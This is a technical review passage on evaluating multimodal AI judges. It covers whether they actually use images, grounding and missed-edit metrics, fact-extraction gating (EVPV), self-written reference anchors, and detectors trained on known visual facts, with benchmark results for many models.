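Other visual benchmarks have a similar weakness. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested models on six widely used visual question sets, with and without the images. The accuracy they reached without images was always larger than the extra accuracy they gained from seeing them. These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but the result shows how well models can score on a visual benchmark using only its text.

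Judges depend far more on the image when the text gives few clues to the answer. In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had judges compare two to four outputs of computer-vision methods and pick the best on a stated criterion, such as sharpness. When the outputs were replaced with blank tiles or pictures from another question, all six judges scored between 26.9% and 33.0%, close to the 32.2% expected by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) scored 68.6% with the right pictures, so its image reliance was roughly 36 points. But the judges kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy when asked only which output looked better overall, so they may not have been checking the stated criterion.

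The image also seems to matter for judging reasoning steps. The judge that Wang and colleagues trained did much worse when given only written facts than when given both the facts and the image. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that judges were generally worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the image was blank.

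Accuracy can also stay almost the same while many verdicts change. Suppose a judge is right on 65 of 100 pairs without the image. If seeing the image corrects 11 of its wrong verdicts and makes 10 of its right ones wrong, the judge is now right on 66 pairs. Its image reliance is only 1 point, although 21 verdicts changed.

In a test by Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, judges reacted to the presence of an image more than to its content. The 13 judges labeled phrases such as "kicked the bucket" as figurative or literal in a sentence, and were told to ignore any accompanying image. An image that matched the meaning in the sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Agreement with people stayed between 53.7% and 54.7%. When the two images led to different labels, the labels followed the meanings shown only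 37% of the time. Because the judges were supposed to ignore the images, the test doesn't show how well they use an image they need.

### Changing the image so that a false claim becomes true

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, object to blank-image tests for a similar reason. In October 2026 they tested nine judges with a blank image and with an image from a different question. On average, the four general-purpose commercial models changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank but only 57% when it was the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) changed 90% for the blank image and 33% for the wrong one. The four general-purpose open models changed fewer verdicts for a blank image (24%) than for a wrong one (41%). A judge can therefore react strongly to a missing image without checking closely what an image shows.

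Their alternative is to change the one fact that a solution misreads. In the bar-chart example, the flawed solution claims that B is 60. The researchers would keep the solution as it is and redraw the chart with B at 60, which makes the claim true. A judge that reads the chart should reject the solution before the edit and accept it afterwards. They also save a copy of the original with no visible change, because some verdicts may change for no good reason. Their Verdict Grounding Score compares the two:

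Grounding score = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change with the re-saved copy

The second share is the judge's verdict instability. It measures only whether verdicts depend on the image, so a judge that ignores the image scores 0, while one that is always right or always wrong scores 1.

A low score is harder to interpret, as three imaginary judges show:

| Chart shown with the claim "B is 60" | Judge that reads every bar | Judge that ignores the chart | Judge that misses the edit |
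|---|---|---|---|
| Original, B at 50 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Re-saved copy, B at 50 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Edited chart, B at 60 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| **Grounding score** | **1** | **0** | **0** |

The last judge would catch the misreading on the original chart, as a user would want. But it still reads B as 50 after the edit, so it gets the same grounding score as a judge that ignores the image. Anyone who relied on that score alone might discard the judge.

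Khanbayov and Kurban separate the two cases with a detection rate. The judge scores a correct solution and a copy with the planted misreading, both with the original image, and the detection rate is the share of pairs in which the correct solution scores higher. Measuring it requires no edited images, and the judge in the last column would do well on it.

### Estimating how many edits a judge misses

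The two scores can be combined into an estimate of missed edits. If a judge prefers the correct solution only when it reads the original fact correctly, its detection rate equals its reading accuracy on the original images. If its verdict on the false claim changes only when it reads the new fact correctly, the share of changed verdicts equals its reading accuracy on the edited images. The difference is the missed-edit rate:

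Missed-edit rate = detection rate − grounding score − verdict instability

GPT-4o (2024) had a detection rate of 0.58 on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. Its grounding score was 0.27 and its verdict instability was 0.08:

0.58 − 0.27 − 0.08 = 0.23

It seems to have read the relevant fact correctly on 58 of 100 original charts and 35 of 100 edited ones. Its grounding score of 0.27 alone would make it look much worse at reading charts.

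The calculation assumes that the image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading agrees with the claim, that the text gives no clue about which solution is correct, and that a judge that misreads the original never reads the planted value instead. The last assumption fails for yes-or-no facts, where the only possible wrong reading is the planted one.

The result is also a net figure. If a judge misreads an original bar but reads the edited one correctly, that case cancels out a missed edit elsewhere.

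A judge that ignores the image can get a high missed-edit rate. With no ties, it would prefer the correct solution about half the time by chance, giving a detection rate of 0.5. Its grounding score and instability would be 0, so the formula would give a missed-edit rate of 0.5. This estimate makes sense only for a judge whose detection rate is above chance.

### Why chance can be below one half

Chance isn't always 0.5, because a judge may give both solutions the same score, and a tie doesn't count as a detection. Suppose a judge that ignores the image ties on 40 of 100 pairs. The text gives it no reason to favour either solution in the other 60, so it should prefer the correct one in about 30. In general:

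Chance detection rate = (1 − share of ties) ÷ 2

Llama 3.2 Vision 11B (2024) gave everything the same score on one set of 16 cases, where its detection rate and the chance rate were both 0. A detection rate below 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that a judge ignores the image or prefers false solutions.

The 0.5 limit assumes that the text contains no clues to the error, which is hard to ensure. One of the test sets shows a map of the United States with one state highlighted and asks for that state's capital. In an early version, the solutions named the state, so judges without the map could reject "Wyoming, whose capital is Denver" from general knowledge, and their detection rate was close to 1. Khanbayov and Kurban removed this clue and another one, which left 22 of the 48 cases. Without the image, the five open judges (the four general-purpose models and VisualPRM) had detection rates between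 0.36 and 0.64 on the remaining cases. The highest rate is above the 0.5 limit, but with only 22 cases this could be luck.

### How the nine judges did

The test used 100 ChartQA cases, 104 yes-or-no cases from HallusionBench, 16 bar charts from MathVista and the 22 maps, which come from ScienceQA. These are averages over the four sets:

| Judge | Detection rate | Grounding score | Missed-edit rate |
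|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash (2026) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B (2025), trained to score steps | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (2024) | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3-8B (2025) | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
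| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B (2024) | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.46 |

Each set has equal weight, so the 22 maps count as much as the 104 HallusionBench cases. This matters for judges that did much better on the maps than on ChartQA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 95% of the errors on the maps but 21% on ChartQA, and GPT-4o detected 95% and 58%. Gemini-3.5-Flash, the only judge from 2026, did better on the larger sets too, detecting 72% on ChartQA and 94% on HallusionBench.

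On ChartQA and HallusionBench, the detection rate was above 0.5 in 15 of 18 combinations of judge and dataset. But with about 100 cases, a judge that guesses with a 0.5 chance of being right could easily score between 0.4 and 0.6, so Llama's 0.51 on ChartQA is weak evidence that it uses the chart. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the ten rates above 0.6.

The judges also scored solutions with a planted logical error, which they could find from the text alone. A judge that ignored the image should detect these more often than visual errors, but most of the eight older judges did the opposite:

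| Judge | ChartQA, visual error | ChartQA, logical error | HallusionBench, visual error | HallusionBench, logical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM-8B (2025) | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| InternVL3-8B (2025) | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (2024) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
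| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B (2024) | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Judges detected a larger share of the visual errors than of the logical errors in 12 of the 16 comparisons. This counts against the idea that judges work mainly from the text, though some of the logical errors may have been hard to notice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception on ChartQA, where it detected 82% of the logical errors but only 21% of the visual ones. Its two rates were almost equal on HallusionBench, so a judge's result on one kind of image may not predict much about its result on another.

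GPT-4o's visual rates are far below its 90.3% on M-JudgeBench, probably in part because here it scored each solution separately instead of comparing the two.

All of these errors are synthetic, and the results don't cover everyday scenes. Khanbayov and Kurban edited photographs from GQA but left them out because people found only 70% of the edits valid after seven rounds of fixes.

### Low grounding scores and missed edits

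In 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the grounding score was no higher than the detection rate. The exception, Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVista, is based on 16 cases. Khanbayov and Kurban noticed this pattern before they worked out the theory, so they wrote down a prediction for a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B (2025), before testing it. The prediction held on all four datasets.

Six combinations had a grounding score below 0.20 but a detection rate above 0.5, so rejecting every judge with a grounding score below 0.20 would have been a mistake in those cases. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B detected the planted error on all 22 maps but had a grounding score of 0. Part of the reason is that the grounding score counts only changes between accepting and rejecting. The scores Llama gave changed by an average of 1.7 points out of 10 after the edit but rarely crossed the pass mark.

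Four of the six cases are on the larger datasets, with detection rates of 0.51, 0.56, 0.58 and 0.71. Only the last, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HallusionBench, is clearly above 0.5, and the model's grounding score there was 0.19. This is good evidence that a judge can use the image and still get a low grounding score, but the six cases aren't equally convincing.

On the two larger datasets, the median judge registered only about 54% of the edits to facts it could otherwise read, which is a weakness in itself. It may have failed to detect the other edits, or detected them but given more weight to prior expectations. The commercial judges may also have memorized some of the original charts, because ChartQA has been public since 2022. That would raise the detection rate without helping them read an edited chart.

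If judges miss edits because the changes are too small to notice, larger edits should change more verdicts. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this on four open judges with 511 edited charts. For three of the judges, larger edits didn't change more verdicts. For the fourth, Llama, the relationship was statistically significant, but the judge's scores hardly varied with the size of the edit. So it is still unclear why judges miss so many edits.

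### Choosing between several solutions

People also use judges to choose the best of several solutions. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this with eight of the judges on ChartQA, adding solutions in which a bar's value was 25% or 50% too high, or 50% too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a solution with a visual error in 11% of cases, the lowest share, and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B did so in 71%.

Neither the detection rate nor the grounding score predicted how often a judge chose a wrong solution. VisualPRM-8B had the highest average on both scores among the eight judges, but it chose a visually wrong solution in 42% of cases. On ChartQA, the rank correlation between the grounding score and the share of wrong choices was 0.00. For the detection rate, the correlation was +0.60 on ChartQA and −0.66 on ScienceQA, so judges that detected more errors tended to make more wrong choices on ChartQA and fewer on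 ScienceQA. With only eight judges, either correlation could be due to chance.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best at choosing the correct solution on ChartQA, even though it had the lowest error detection rate there. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that a judge that abstains instead of telling solutions apart can still rank the correct one first without detecting any error.

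## The same judge with and without written visual facts

How much a written reference adds depends on how well the judge does without one. With a reference, a judge catches a misreading if the reference covers the claim and the judge matches the two correctly. Without one, it has to read the fact correctly from the image and then use that reading in its verdict. A simple model treats each pair of conditions as a product:

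Detection rate with a reference = coverage × matching accuracy

Detection rate from the image = correct reading × use of the reading

Suppose a set of solutions contains 100 misreadings. A reference-free judge reads the fact correctly in 85 of these cases and flags the error in 80% of those, so it catches 68. A judge that has only a reference, and correctly matches 95% of the claims the reference covers, does better once the reference covers more than about 72% of the misreadings (0.68 ÷ 0.95). The numbers here and in the table are only illustrative.

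| Reference-free judge | Correct reading | Use of the reading | Detection rate | Coverage a reference needs to equal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 38% |
| Middling | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 72% |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 95% |

A reference with 75% coverage would catch twice as many misreadings as the weak judge but fewer than the strong one. As judges improve, a reference has to be nearly complete to catch as many misreadings as they do. That is realistic for a chart with a data table but much less so for a photograph.

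The middling judge resembles Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025). If every correct preference in the test by Park and colleagues came from a correct reading, that model read 86% of the facts correctly and used 81% of those readings. Both figures are uncertain because some correct preferences may have been lucky guesses.

Matching accuracy can be far below 95%. In *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026), one model captioned video frames without seeing the claims about them, and a small language model then decided whether each caption supported a claim. With a strict prompt, the language model rejected all 40 claims, including some that nearly repeated the caption. For example, it rejected "squirrel" because the caption had "squirrel character". With a prompt that allowed paraphrase, it accepted all 40.

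The model also leaves out false alarms and assumes the judge uses a reading at a fixed rate. Khanbayov and Kurban found that wording can affect the verdict. On bar charts from MathVista, three of four open judges scored correct solutions about 7 to 9 out of 10 when the solutions concluded "yes", but only 3 to 5 when they concluded "no".

A judge with both the image and a reference has two chances to catch each misreading. If each check catches 68% and they fail independently, together they catch 1 − 0.32 × 0.32, or 90%. But if each check also wrongly flags 10% of correct steps, together they wrongly flag 19%. The benefit is smaller if the reference comes from a model that misreads the same images as the judge.

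### True facts from a simulator

The cleanest test would run the same judge with and without human-verified facts, and count misreadings separately from other errors. No published study seems to have done this. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its facts come from a simulator, so they are correct by construction, but its judge gives verdicts on whole tasks and doesn't label reasoning steps.

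The tasks take place in small grid worlds, where an agent might have to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. For each successful run, the researchers change something in the world, such as the position of the goal, and replay the same actions so that the run fails. The judge gets credit for a pair only if it accepts the successful run and rejects the failed one. Random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right.

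GPT-5.4 (2026) got 46 of 98 pairs right from pictures and 75 right from the simulator's written record of the world. It had trouble reading the pictures. In a separate test, its descriptions of single frames averaged 0.62 out of 1, and only 11% scored 0.9 or higher.

In terms of the model, suppose the written record removes every reading error. GPT-5.4 then uses the facts well in 77% of pairs (75 of 98) and reads the pictures correctly in about 61% (46 of 75). This division is rough because each pair needs two correct verdicts. The record may also have made it easier to work out the goal of the task, which Zhang and colleagues mention as another possible bottleneck. GPT-5.4 still failed on 23 pairs when given true facts, so better reading alone would not have fixed every failure.

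Written facts may help partly because text is easier for a judge to handle than a crowded picture. In another of their tests, GPT-4o (2024) judged 22% of pairs correctly when it saw the frames of a run as one combined picture, and 72% when it saw them as separate pictures. However, the prompts also differed, and the average difference across ten models was not statistically significant.

### Facts from another model

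Simulators can't supply facts about ordinary charts and photographs. In *Grounding the Score* (March 2026), Wang and colleagues have a model extract the facts instead. Their method, Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV), has five parts:

1. The solver writes the visual claim that each step relies on, or "null" if there is none.
2. An extractor model reads the image and question once and lists visual facts, each with a confidence from 0 to 1.
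3. A program compares each claim with the list and gives it a support score from 0 to 1.
4. The program combines the support scores into one reliability score for the solution.
5. A gate uses the reliability score to shrink the judge's scores for steps that rely on visual claims.

The extractor runs only once per image, and every step of every solution to the same question can use its list. The method therefore takes less computation than one that calls a visual tool repeatedly during a solution.

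To check a claimed number, the program looks for a fact about the same object and property. If the two values differ by less than 15% of the claimed value, the claim's support equals the fact's confidence. Otherwise its support is 0. Suppose the extractor lists A = 40 and B = 50 for the bar chart, both with a confidence of 0.95. "A is 40" gets 0.95. "B is 60" gets 0 because it is off by 10, or 17% of 60. "B is 58" would still get 0.95 because it is off by only 14%.

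Relations are harder to check this way. The program looks for a fact with the same type of relation and measures how many words the object names share, ignoring the order of the objects. "A is taller than B" would therefore get the same support as "B is taller than A".

The program gives 0.5 to a claim it can't classify. It gives 0 to a claim it can classify but can't find on the list, the same score it gives a claim that the list contradicts.

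The reliability score is the geometric mean of the M support scores:

Reliability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M)^(1/M)

The program first adds one millionth to each score, so a single zero doesn't reduce the product to zero. A geometric mean is low if any value is very low. Support scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.05 give a reliability of about 0.45, while their ordinary average is 0.71. If the last claim contains a wrong number, its support is 0 and the reliability is 0.03.

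The gate turns this into a multiplier:

Gate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (reliability − 0.5)))

A reliability of 0.45 gives a gate of 0.38, and a reliability of 0.03 gives 0.01. The judge scores each visual step from −1 to 1, and the program multiplies that score by the gate. Other steps keep their scores.

One wrong number lowers the visual scores less in a longer solution. If it is one of 20 claims and the others all have a support of 0.95, reliability is 0.48 and the gate is 0.44, which roughly halves the visual scores. In a short solution, the same misreading reduces them almost to zero.

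### The gate and the labels

Suppose a judge misses the misreading in the bar-chart solution and gives every step a score of 0.9. The two visual claims have support scores of 0.95 and 0, so reliability is about 0.001 and the gate is 0.007.

| Step | Judge's score | Score after the gate |
|---|---|---|
| A is 40 | 0.9 | 0.006 |
| B is 60 | 0.9 | 0.006 |
| The rise is 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Growth is 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

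The whole solution shares one reliability score, so the correct reading of A loses its score along with the wrong reading of B. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest scoring the reliability of each step in future.

The gate also can't turn a positive score into a negative one. Wang and colleagues describe a step as correct if its score is above zero, so all four steps still count as correct, including "B is 60". Under that rule, the gate can't improve the step labels.

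The gate can change which of several solutions ranks first. To rank solutions, EVPV rescales each step's score to between 0 and 1 and takes the geometric mean. The gate lowers this solution's ranking score from 0.95 to 0.69, while a solution with both heights right stays at about 0.95. The correct solution therefore ranks first, although the judge gave both the same scores.

When the judge catches the misreading, the gate raises the ranking score instead of lowering it. If the judge gives "B is 60" a score of −0.9 and the other steps 0.9, the ranking score is 0.46 before the gate. The gate pulls both negative and positive scores toward zero, so the ranking score rises to 0.69.

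Ranking with EVPV raised the accuracy of InternVL2.5-8B (2024) on six benchmarks from 32.8% with one solution to 41.7% with the best of eight. VisualPRM (2025) reached 41.4% without fact-checking. For the larger InternVL2.5-38B, accuracy was 55.2% with EVPV and 50.7% with VisualPRM. The two methods also use different trained judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the facts.

### Gains from showing the judge the facts

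EVPV did improve step labels on VisualProcessBench. The likely reason is that, when Wang and colleagues add EVPV to an existing judge, they also put the extracted facts in its prompt. The judge sees the image in both conditions:

| Judge | Macro-F1 without facts | Macro-F1 with facts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B (2025) | 58.51 | 65.45 | 6.94 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 57.19 | 59.99 | 2.80 |
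| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision (2025) | 62.77 | 64.91 | 2.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 67.13 | 68.64 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B (2025) | 58.22 | 59.26 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 53.57 | 54.29 | 0.72 |

All six judges improved overall with the written facts, but most of the gains were small. GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-VL-30B each did worse with the facts on two of the benchmark's five parts. Gemini 2.5 Pro without the facts beat every other judge in the table with them, so using a better judge helped more than adding the facts.

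Qwen3-VL-235B gained the most by far. Wang and colleagues had also used it to write the extractor's training examples, which were lists of facts for 26,454 questions, written with access to the correct solutions. The extractor, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could therefore learn which facts usually matter to a solution, and pointing those out may help a judge. Qwen3-VL-235B may also use facts more effectively when they're written in its own style. A less likely explanation is that the extractor, with 7 billion parameters, reads images better than a model with 235 billion, although training on this one task may have helped it.

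### Taking away the image, the facts or both

For Wang and colleagues' own judge, which they trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025), the macro-F1 scores in the four conditions form a two-by-two table:

| | With extracted facts | Without facts | Gain from facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With the image** | 67.46 | 62.11 | 5.35 |
| **Without the image** | 54.93 | 48.23 | 6.70 |
| **Gain from the image** | 12.53 | 13.88 | |

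The image adds more than twice as much as the facts. The facts add nearly as much for a judge that has the image as for one that doesn't, so the two gains overlap very little. The judge with the image must have failed to read some of the listed facts from it, or read them and not used them.

A five-point gain in macro-F1 is substantial. If a judge still flags 20% of correct steps, detecting 55% of incorrect steps instead of 45% would raise its macro-F1 on this benchmark from about 63 to 68. But some of the additional errors it detects may not be misreadings, since a list of lengths and angles can also help a judge check a calculation.

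The size of the gain is also uncertain. The full results include a second test with the image and no extracted facts, which scored 64.14 rather than 62.11. Compared with that score, the facts add only 3.3 points. Two tests with neither image nor facts also differ, at 48.23 and 47.07. If a small change in set-up can move a score by one or two points, the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-30B and GPT-4o mini may mean little.

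It's also unclear how this judge receives the facts. According to the formula in the paper, its input is only the image, the question and the steps so far, and its labels depend on whether its own score is above zero. If so, removing the facts should not change its labels. But the names of the test conditions suggest that the facts are listed in its prompt, as they are for the other judges.

### Captions, shuffled facts and missing facts

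Wang and colleagues also replaced or damaged the list of facts:

| What the judge has besides the image | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Extracted facts | 67.46 |
| An ordinary caption | 63.38 |
| Nothing | 62.11 |
| A noisy caption | 61.18 |
| Shuffled facts | 59.82 |
| A list with facts deleted | 35.77 |

A caption hardly helped a judge that had the image, probably because captions rarely mention the value or relation that a step relies on. It helped a judge without the image more, raising its score from 48.23 to 52.49.

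Shuffling keeps the facts but attaches them to the wrong objects, as if the list gave A = 50 and B = 40. The judge did worse with the shuffled list than with the image alone, so it must have relied on the list to some extent over its own reading of the image. In a related test, macro-F1 fell steadily for every judge as more of the list's entries were changed, though only slightly while the share was small.

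Deleting facts lowered the score far more, to 35.77, which is below the 40.6 a judge would get by approving every step. A judge that rejected 84% of steps at random would score about the same, which suggests that this judge rejected most steps, whether or not they were correct.

Wang and colleagues say only that the method fails when the facts are too incomplete, but their matching rule suggests why. If A = 40 is missing from the list, the true claim "A is 40" has no more support than "B is 60", and a judge that assumes the list is complete would reject both. An empty list does less harm, perhaps because the judge then uses the image instead.

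The gate could add to the problem if the actual cut-off for a correct step is slightly above zero, because every visual step with a nearly erased score would then count as wrong. Such a cut-off would also explain why macro-F1 changed by up to 0.7 points when Wang and colleagues adjusted the gate, which shouldn't happen with a cut-off at exactly zero. Parsing failures could also be the cause. Their software labels a step incorrect whenever it can't parse an output, so deletions that disrupted the judge's output format would also have made steps count as wrong.

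Whichever explanation is right, a partial list can be much worse than none. The prompt for outside judges tells them to reject a step that contradicts the image, the question or the earlier steps, but not what to do with a claim that the list leaves out. Telling the judge that the list may be incomplete would be an easy change to test.

### How accurate the extracted facts are

Human annotators checked the extractor's output on 534 images from six benchmarks. The original sample had 600 images, but the extractor's output was missing or invalid for the other 66.

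| Type of fact | Listed facts that the image supports | Necessary facts that are on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 83.2% | 90.4% |
| Relations | 73.8% | 88.3% |
| Structure, such as a cone on top of a cylinder | 88.7% | 94.9% |
| All | 82.2% | 91.5% |

The average list had about seven facts, of which 1.3 were wrong. More than a quarter of the relations were wrong, often because the extractor confused line labels or missed a subtle geometric relation. The facts still helped the judge overall, so human-verified facts would probably help it more.

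The last column is similar to coverage, but it counts only the facts that a correct solution needs. Real solutions can also make unnecessary claims, such as "C is 35", so coverage is probably lower than 91.5%.

The extractor and the trained judge are also both versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so they may misread the same bar. The list would then repeat the judge's mistake, and the simple model's figure of 90% for two independent checks would be too high.

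Relying on the solver to declare its own visual claims is another weakness. In a human check of 1,780 steps, solvers failed to declare a visual claim in 5.9% of the steps that should have had one. The rate was 10.6% for InternVL2.5-8B and 1.2% for InternVL2.5-38B. The gate leaves the scores of steps with no declared claim unchanged, even if they misread the image.

### References that the judge writes itself

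A judge can also write its own reference, without an annotator or extractor. Zou and colleagues compared three versions of this with an ordinary judge that has only the image and two candidate answers. In the first, the judge captions the image. In the second, it answers the question before it sees the candidates. In the third, their own method BIRCH, the judge corrects both candidates against the image and merges them into one text, called an anchor. In all three, the judge still has the image when it compares the candidates with the text it wrote.

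The table shows how often each judge agreed with people on MLLM-as-a-Judge:

| Judge | No reference | Caption | Own answer | Corrected anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 66.5% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B (2024) | 65.3% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 66.9% | 66.9% | 68.3% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 67.6% | 68.0% | 69.2% | 73.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B (2025) | 65.4% | 65.7% | 66.2% | 71.2% |
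| Phi-4-multimodal (2025) | 59.2% | 59.1% | 59.1% | 63.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B (2024) | 59.0% | 58.9% | 58.0% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (2023) | 56.2% | 54.7% | 53.3% | 59.5% |

Captions and self-written answers made little difference, and each lowered the scores of five of the eight judges. Uppaal and colleagues also found a small effect when their judge described the image first. Anchors raised every judge's score by 2.6 to 9.8 points, both here and on VL-RewardBench.

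Captions and self-written answers both have low coverage, but the judges handled the missing facts in opposite ways. In one example, a candidate claims that a park's name is carved on a bench, although no name is visible. The judge's caption doesn't mention a name, so the judge accepts the claim. When the judge instead answers the question itself, it writes that the image shows no name and then rejects the claim.

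A judge that writes its own reference answer can reject a true claim because that answer doesn't mention it. Asked what the red street signs in a photo mean, GPT-4o wrote that they are "No Entry" signs. It then rejected the better candidate for adding that the signs stand at the beginning of the street, which its own answer hadn't mentioned. For the same reason, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the claim that a Volkswagen was probably electric or hybrid, although the photo shows a charging cable plugged into the car.

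The results for GPT-4o show both effects:

| Reference | Accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer | Accuracy when people preferred the less informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Own answer | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| Corrected anchor | 90.1% | 45.3% |

The self-written answer reduced GPT-4o's informativeness bias and led it to reject more details, both false and true. The more informative answer is the better one in most of the benchmark's pairs, so overall accuracy fell. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, GPT-4o's accuracy would have risen slightly, from 55.8% to 56.3%. A self-written answer could therefore be more useful for finding misreadings than the overall scores suggest, though it would also raise more false alarms.

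An anchor avoids most of these gaps because it starts from the candidates' own claims. If one candidate says where the signs stand, the judge has to check that detail, then keep, correct or remove it. In the bar chart example, the judge would look at bar B, change "B is 60" to "B is 50" and compare the solution with the corrected version. LookBack similarly turns each claim into a question.

In terms of the simple model, an anchor mainly helps the judge use what it can already read. It may also improve the reading itself by showing the judge where to look. When asked which country is highlighted on a map, Llama 3.2 Vision 90B answered New Zealand and then rejected a candidate that named both Australia and New Zealand. But the anchor it wrote from the candidates correctly included both countries.

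The method works less well for judges with poor vision. The gain was 9.3 points for GPT-4o but only 3.3 for LLaVA-1.5-13B. When GPT-5 (2025) scored correctness, anchors from Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.4 and those from LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.7, compared with 3.1 and 3.2, respectively, for the original candidates. Writing an anchor also takes an extra pass, which increased the time per comparison for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

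These scores measure agreement with people's preferences between whole answers, so they don't measure how many misread steps an anchor would catch. Zou and colleagues corrected what they considered labelling errors in both benchmarks before the test. All four methods used the same revised labels, so the corrections are unlikely to explain the large gains. However, the scores aren't directly comparable with those from the original benchmarks.

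An anchor that starts from the candidates can also repeat their mistakes. One question asks how many likes a TikTok user had, and the chart shows 5,200 million. A candidate answered 5.2 million, and GPT-4o copied that number into its anchor. GPT-4o then rejected the correct answer because it didn't match the anchor.

A correct anchor doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. In another example, the question is what fills a boy's balloon. One candidate answer is a light gas, and the other has more detail but doesn't include what is inside. The judge wrote a reliable anchor and still chose the more detailed answer. Even with anchors, GPT-4o agreed with people on fewer than half of the pairs in which they preferred the less informative answer.

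## Detectors trained on known visual facts

Writing a reference description for every image takes work, and a judge without one may misread the image. Researchers can instead train a detector on images whose visual facts they know. They use those facts to label reasoning steps as correct or wrong, and train the detector to predict the labels from the image. The detector can then check reasoning steps about new images without a reference.

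The bar chart's data table gives B = 50, so the training set could pair the chart with the step "B is 50", labelled correct, and with "B is 60", labelled wrong. The detector never sees the table, so it has to read the chart to get both labels right, unless the wording of the steps reveals the label. Training on many such charts may teach it to read bars better, or to check steps against its reading more reliably. Researchers need data tables only for the training charts.

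Few training labels come from known facts alone. More often, a stronger model labels steps as right or wrong based on the image, so the detector also learns from that model's misreadings.

### Separate labels for perception steps

In September 2025, Ong and colleagues trained two process reward models from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-4.1 wrote the training solutions, and o4-mini labelled their perception and reasoning steps separately, stopping at the first error. This produced 1.32 million labelled steps, about 17% of them wrong.

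o4-mini had no list of visual facts to work from. Ong and colleagues did have a second source of labels, since they also sampled continuations of each step, as in VisualPRM's training data. They used it to discard 13,153 solutions that o4-mini had passed but the continuations had not. They kept all 224,315 solutions in which o4-mini reported an error, so its false alarms stayed in the training data. The two sources agreed on only about 20% of the solutions with errors. Even so, training on o4-mini's labels gave better results than training on labels from the continuations alone.

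Known visual facts are used only for testing. PuzzleVQA, a set of abstract visual puzzles, includes a true description of each picture. GPT-4.1 rephrased 1,000 of these descriptions and wrote a false version of each, with one small change to a detail such as a colour, number or position. The resulting test, PerceptionProcessBench, has 1,000 true and 1,000 false perception steps.

| Detector | F1 |
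|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 56.3 |
| 3B, trained | 66.8 |
| 7B, trained | 70.3 |
| 3B or 7B, trained without perception labels | 33.3 |

### What a score of 33.3 means

Ong and colleagues don't state how they averaged F1, but 33.3 is exactly the macro-F1 of a detector that calls every step correct. Half of the steps it approves are correct, and it approves all of the correct ones:

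F1 on correct steps = 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

F1 on wrong steps = 0

Macro-F1 = (0.667 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.333

This fits the paper's observation that the models trained without perception labels tended to approve every perception step. The table reports macro-F1, on which guessing scores about 50, so both trained models learned something. If it reported F1 on correct steps alone, a detector could get 66.7 by approving everything, and the trained 3B model's 66.8 would not show that it had learned anything.

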